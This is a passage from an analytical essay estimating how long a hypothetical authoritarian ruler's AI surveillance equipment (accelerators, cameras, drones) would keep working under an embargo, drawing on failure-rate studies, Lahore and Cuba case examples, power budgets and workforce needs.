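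Newer chips draw more power. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to train a large model, and Tom's Hardware puts their failure rate at about 9 percent a year, though not every failure was permanent. It also reports an unnamed Google architect's claim that a heavily used GPU lasts three years at most, which would make *w* at least a third.

Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced this claim to an anonymous investor's screenshot, apparently from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews. He disputes it by citing Google's statement that it still runs eight-year-old chips of its own design at full load. The head of Amazon's cloud business, whom he also cites, said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Both companies benefit if investors think their hardware lasts, but the Titan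 data also fit a longer life.

Cooling makes a large difference to how long chips last. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and Goedecke notes that more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the bottom cages survived three years. After six years, survival there was above 90 percent in the coolest positions but only a little over 60 percent in the warmest. A ruler who cut back on cooling to save electricity would lose his chips sooner.

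Under an embargo, the number of breakdowns that need a part or a specialist from abroad matters more than the total number. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in IBM's AI clusters and says that many of the failures required repair by the vendor. If none of the failures could be repaired, *w* would be between 0.24 and 0.6, and the hypothetical police would run short of servers within four years.

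*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports much better reliability in an academic system at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Over 855 days, the system's 848 A40 and A100 chips had 63,253 errors, but one faulty GPU produced more than half of them. Uncorrectable memory errors affected fewer than 1 percent of the 848 chips, mostly during the testing phase, and staff could usually clear other faults by resetting a chip or rebooting a computer.

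A failing chip also does less harm to a police force than to an AI company. Training a large model uses thousands of chips at once, and one failure stops them all. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that in Meta's research clusters, a job on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before something failed, while a job on eight ran for 47.7 days. But each processor that matches faces works on its own batch of video, so when one fails, the police lose a few dozen camera feeds until someone moves them to another machine.

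### Cameras without a repair contract

A police official in Uganda, quoted by Sunday Monitor, said that dust and rain shorten the life of street cameras, but it is uncertain by how much. In IPVM's *Failure Rate Of Outdoor Cameras?*, a discussion on a trade website, one contributor put the share of cameras that fail within three years at about 1 percent for the Swedish brand Axis, 5 percent for Hikvision and 10 percent for its Chinese rival Dahua. Those figures imply a *w* between 0.003 and 0.035. Another contributor, who had installed cameras on mountains and seafronts, said that most makes lasted three or four years, which implies a *w* of about 0.3.

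How often cities buy new cameras is a poor guide to how long the old ones would last, because many are replaced while they still work. IPVM's *Stats* (2018) reports a survey of more than 130 installers in which 60 percent of the cameras they replaced still worked. The number of cameras out of order on a given day depends on how quickly they are repaired as well as how often they fail, so it doesn't show the wear-out rate on its own. If a tenth of a city's cameras fail each year and a repair takes three months, 2.5 percent will be out of order at any time. In Delhi, a government audit found 7,535 of about 280,000 cameras offline, or about 2.7 percent, according to ThePrint's *Delhi* (2026). The Patriot lists network faults, power cuts and theft of parts among the causes.

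Repairs can be slow even without an embargo. Coventry City Council, in England, took between 38 and 240 days to repair the faulty cameras it listed in response to a freedom of information request.

Lahore, in Pakistan, is a better example of what happens when foreign support stops. The city opened a police camera network in 2016, with a foreign company under contract to maintain it for five years. The network's chief operating officer said the company reneged on the deal (Ilyas, 2022, *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative*). By September 2022, about 2,000 of 8,000 cameras were defective, some for more than two years. Dawn put the count higher that month, at 2,500 of 7,678.

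If all of these cameras failed within about two years of the dispute, *w* was between 0.14 and 0.2. If the failures had built up since 2016, *w* was nearer 0.07. In Lok Sujag's *A blurred image*, the same official gave yet another figure, 1,500, so the authorities may not have known exactly how many cameras worked.

Lahore's surveillance camera network recovered through imports that an embargo would have blocked. In July 2023 a Chinese contractor imported cameras, batteries and screens to restore 2,000 cameras, according to Dawn's *Chinese firm imports gadgets to restore PSCA cameras* (2023).

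Neglect can do even more damage than a lost supplier. In September 2023, only 69 of the 499 cameras in Durban, South Africa, were working, according to *Only 14% CCTV cameras functional in eThekwini* (Sewshanker, 2023). Sewshanker was an opposition councillor attacking the city government, but she was citing a report to the council's own safety committee. Durban was not under an embargo. A ruler who depended on his cameras would presumably maintain them better.

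### Drones, robots and the sums again

The rate of 0.5 for drones is an assumption. It would be right if each drone flew 250 times a year and one flight in 500 ended in a loss. The ruler could lower the rate by saving his drones for a crisis, whereas cameras and servers have to run all day to be useful. But losses would rise again in a crisis, since a crowd can throw things at a low-flying drone or jam its radio link. Drones also use up batteries, which typically last for a few hundred charges and slowly lose capacity even in storage, so a ruler can't stockpile them indefinitely.

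No police force has used ground robots against crowds enough to show how fast the machines wear out. The robots have motors, joints and batteries, and people would attack them, so they would probably last no longer than drones.

The table applies the various rates to a stock that starts at 100, with a minimum of 40.

| Equipment | *w* | Years with no leakage | Years with *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
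| GPUs, at Titan's rate of first failures | 0.035 | 26 | No limit |
| GPUs, at the rate for Meta's H100s | 0.09 | 10 | 16 |
| GPUs, at IBM's rates with no repairs | 0.24 to 0.6 | 1.5 to 3.8 | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| Cameras, at the forum's Hikvision rate | 0.017 | 54 | No limit |
| Cameras, at Lahore's rate after the dispute | 0.14 to 0.2 | 4.6 to 6.5 | 5.5 to 8.6 |
| Drones, assumed | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The longest estimates of how long equipment would last mean only that something else would fail first. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where about 0.05 percent of one type of network switch crashed or had a critical error each month. At that rate a stock of switches would last 150 years, but no electronic equipment lasts that long.

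How long the equipment lasts also depends heavily on repair. In the available evidence, accelerators last anywhere from one and a half to 26 years, and most of that gap is explained by whether local staff can get a failed machine working again. For a well-run force with some spare parts, five to ten years seems a fair guess for cameras and ten or more for accelerators.

### A few hundred chips a year

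To keep a stock above the minimum forever, the leakage each year must be *w* times *M*. For the hypothetical ruler's 10,000 accelerators, that is 360 a year at the rate for Meta's chips. He would also need 1,000 drones a year, and about 56,000 cameras a year at the lower Lahore rate.

These are small numbers. The middle estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 was 140,000, almost 400 times what he needs. Used chips would also work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that there are too few buyers of second-hand AI chips to absorb all the chips that big data centres will discard. If so, old chips will become cheap and plentiful, and a seller with a large stock may not look closely at a buyer who wants a few hundred. Fortune (2025) adds that even the graphics processors in games consoles could do AI work, and no customs service can keep those out of a country.

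Stockpiling before the embargo helps too. If the ruler buys *k* times his normal stock in advance, he gains

$$\frac{\ln k}{w}$$

extra years. Doubling the stock adds 6.9 years for servers at a *w* of 0.1, but only 1.4 years for drones. The gain for servers is probably larger in practice, since a chip in a sealed box wears out more slowly than one in use.

He could also make his own equipment, which has the same effect in the model as leakage. Many countries that can import the parts could make cameras and small drones, but not accelerators, and new designs cause trouble at first. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of more than 1,600 newly introduced accelerators that averaged 5.52 disruptions a day during its initial deployment. Home-made chips would cause less trouble in face matching, where each machine works alone, than in training.

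### Getting by with less

Better software lowers *M*, because each remaining chip does more. Fortune reports that software improvements made five-year-old A100s two to three times faster. If software doubles in efficiency, *M* falls from 40 to 20, and servers with a wear-out rate of 0.1 last 16.1 years instead of 9.2. With leakage of 2 percent, they last indefinitely instead of for 13.9 years.

Efficiency may also improve steadily. If the number of chips needed for a task falls at a yearly rate *g*, and nothing leaks in, the police fall short after

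$$T = \frac{\ln(S_0/M_0)}{w - g}$$

years, where *M*₀ is the minimum on the first day. At *w* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.05 this is 18 years. If *g* is at least 0.1, software improves as fast as the chips die and the shortage never comes. The ruler wouldn't have to write the software himself, since he could copy openly published models. His demands might grow as well, however, if he wanted the system to interpret everything on screen and not just match faces.

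No program can see through a dead camera, but the police may need fewer cameras than they have. Suppose a share *p* of them work and a wanted person passes *n* on the way across the city. The chance that at least one working camera films him is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If 40 percent of cameras work, someone who passes ten of them has a 99 percent chance of being filmed. If 20 percent work, the chance is 89 percent. The real chances are lower, because software misses some faces and broken cameras tend to cluster in the same districts. People usually can't tell a broken camera from a working one, so broken ones may keep deterring them for some time.

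Evidence from Lahore supports the same conclusion. The chief operating officer told Lok Sujag that his staff could watch only 60 to 70 cameras at a time, so a few thousand broken ones made little difference to live monitoring. He also told Dawn that the authority had identified 137,000 places where it hoped to use privately owned cameras. That is about 18 times as many as the police had installed. Shops and housing estates buy cameras for their own reasons, and a sender would have to embargo all of those cameras too.

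### Twenty-five megawatts

A million cameras at 10 watts each use 10 megawatts. If an AI accelerator uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10,000 of them use 15 megawatts. Together they need about 25 megawatts. Phone masts, switches and data storage might double that.

Even a grid severely short of power can meet this demand. Infobae's *Cuba se queda a oscuras* (2026) reports that Cuba expected to have only 960 megawatts available at the evening peak on 4 November 2026, against demand of 2,850. The Rio Times gives 1,058 megawatts for 1 December. These figures come from the state utility, which has little reason to exaggerate the shortage. The hypothetical regime's cameras and accelerators would use less than 3 percent of the power Cuba had available, and its whole surveillance system perhaps 5 percent, although it polices a country about five times as large.

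The data centres would be fairly easy to protect, since a ruler can give a few buildings priority, as other rulers have done with fuel. If the grid collapsed completely, diesel generators could run the accelerators on about 600 barrels a day, close to the amount needed for 5,000 patrol vehicles.

The cameras are harder to keep running because they draw power from the same circuits as everyone else. Infobae reports that some parts of Cuba went without electricity for 70 to 89 hours straight at the end of October, and that one province had 121 damaged transformers. Running a 10-watt camera for 89 hours takes 890 watt-hours, more than an ordinary car battery holds. A small solar panel with a larger battery could do it, but a million of them would be expensive, tempt thieves, and need new batteries every few years. The ruler would more likely keep cameras running in the capital and around important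 sites, and let those in poor districts lose power.

### Failures that hit everything at once

The stock model assumes that machines break one by one, but some failures disable thousands at once. A sender would do far more damage by causing such a failure than by waiting for machines to wear out.

In Lahore, two thirds of the police cameras still worked in 2022, but Dawn reported that almost none of the 1,000 with facial recognition did. The cause was probably something those cameras shared, such as software or servers that only the contractor could maintain, since rain and dust can't explain such a difference. Dawn doesn't give the cause.

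A surveillance system in Nairobi that cost 437 million shillings stood idle. The Standard quotes a county official as saying that the Chinese contractor had not resumed maintenance because of an unpaid bill for 7.2 million shillings, less than 2 percent of the system's cost.

Even a lack of lubricating oil can stop a power plant. One at Varadero, Cuba, was due to shut down in early November 2026 because it had run out, according to Infobae's *Cuba inicia noviembre con una previsión de apagones de hasta 1,922 megavatios* (2026). The shutdown would take 47 megawatts off the grid, nearly twice what the hypothetical regime's cameras and accelerators use.

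Software can fail in the same way. Many devices check a digital certificate before they connect, and certificates expire. In December 2018 an expired certificate in equipment from the Swedish company Ericsson cut off mobile data for some 30 million customers of the British network O2 for most of a day, until Ericsson fixed the problem. A supplier taking part in an embargo could cause a similar failure by declining to issue a new certificate, without attacking anything. Revoking licences remotely would be faster, but it would work only on machines that are online.

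A ruler can prepare for an embargo by buying from several suppliers so that no single one can stop everything, insisting on software that works without contacting its maker, and storing unusual parts. Skilled engineers can often bypass a licence check or set a machine's clock back. But the ruler has to find the weak point before whoever imposes the embargo does, and buying from several suppliers makes repair harder.

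The parts of the system depend on one another, so it can run only until the first essential part runs out. A drone fleet with enough accelerators for ten years would still stop after two if its batteries ran out then. The sender could therefore concentrate on one item that wears out quickly, comes from few producers and has no good substitute. Drone motors and batteries wear out quickly, but Chinese firms make most of the world's small drones and lithium batteries, so targeting these parts would work only if China joined the embargo.

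### The people who keep it running

The Illinois system gives some idea of how often accelerators need attention. One component of its A40 and A100 chips, a small processor that handles management tasks, failed 2,136 times in 855 days, and each time someone had to reset the chip or reboot the computer. At the same rate, 10,000 accelerators would need about 30 resets or reboots a day. Cui and colleagues mention that Amazon's cloud business recommends switching this component off, though doing so somewhat reduces performance.

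Repairing cameras would take more people. At the lower Lahore rate, about 140,000 of a million cameras would fail in the first year. If a two-person crew could repair six a day for 250 working days, the ruler would need around 95 crews, or 190 people, plus drivers, warehouse staff and people to fix cut cables and power faults. Programmers, drone mechanics and network engineers might bring the total to several thousand.

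That is a tiny workforce compared with the hundreds of thousands of police and informers it would replace. The ruler could pay all of them very well, house them together and watch them closely. But they could still refuse to work, and each would be harder to replace than a policeman. An embargo would make them more important, because keeping old equipment running takes more skill than installing new equipment. Foreign employers want their skills, so the ruler might also have to stop them from leaving the country. If a few turned against him, they could delete a database or change the passwords, which would stop the machines much sooner than wear would.

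### Worn-out parts and deserting guards

An embargo on equipment is likely to put more pressure on a ruler who relies on automated police than economic pain puts on other rulers. A ruler short of money can frighten, flatter or feed the people who might desert him. A ruler under an equipment embargo cannot replace a burnt-out motor through these methods or through popularity, and more money at home does not help if a few suppliers control the part and all refuse to sell it to him.

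The ruler can still bribe wholesalers in third countries and customs officers at the border, and he needs only a few hundred chips and a thousand drones a year. A friendly neighbour could supply them openly. Western governments also have the most influence over parts he can largely do without, the advanced chips controlled by a few companies in allied countries. China dominates the drones and batteries that he would lose first. Police equipment has no obvious part that would be as hard to replace as aircraft engines have been for Russian airlines.

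The other difference is that each desertion makes further desertions more likely, because a guard who sees others leave has less to fear from leaving and more to fear from staying. One camera's failure does not make another camera more likely to fail, unless the failures share a cause.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this mechanism in 1978, using the example of a crowd deciding whether to riot. It also applies to a force of 100 guards in which one will desert whatever the others do, a second will desert once he sees one man gone, a third once two have gone, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99 leave. The first desertion sets off all the rest. But if the second guard needs to see two desertions instead of one, only the first man leaves and the other 99 stay, even though the two forces look the same from outside.

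When rebels attacked from northern Syria in late November 2024, government soldiers abandoned one city after another. Their pay had lost most of its value over years of war and sanctions. Bashar al-Assad announced a 50 percent pay rise but fled days later, less than two weeks after the attack began. Sanctions were at most part of the cause, since his Russian and Iranian allies were too busy elsewhere to save him, and the same army had survived more than a decade of war.

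Punishment may therefore have no effect for years and then a large one all at once. Wearing out the equipment is slower but more predictable, for the ruler as well as the sender. A ruler who counts his remaining drones can see a shortage coming a year ahead, which gives him time to find a smuggler, build a workshop or recruit guards. The sender also has to keep the embargo tight until the equipment fails. Servers that last 9.2 years would run for longer than two American presidential terms, and the embargo on Iraq was leaking badly after ten years.

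Escribà-Folch and Wright found that personalist rulers under sanctions had a 9.29 percent risk of losing office each year. As a rough comparison, such a ruler would have about a 59 percent chance of losing office before those servers ran short. Pressure that works through people has therefore usually been quicker than waiting for equipment to run short, at least against rulers who depended on people. The risk would presumably be much lower for a ruler who no longer did, and the sender might have little left to try except denying the regime supplies.

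The drones and robots that replace armed men, however, will probably wear out first. If the hypothetical ruler lost them after two years and kept most of his cameras for five or more, he could still identify his opponents but would again need people to arrest them. He would have to recruit these people quickly, during the embargo, from a population he had not relied on for years. A cautious ruler would avoid this by never dismissing his most loyal units, but he would then still have to worry about whether they would obey.
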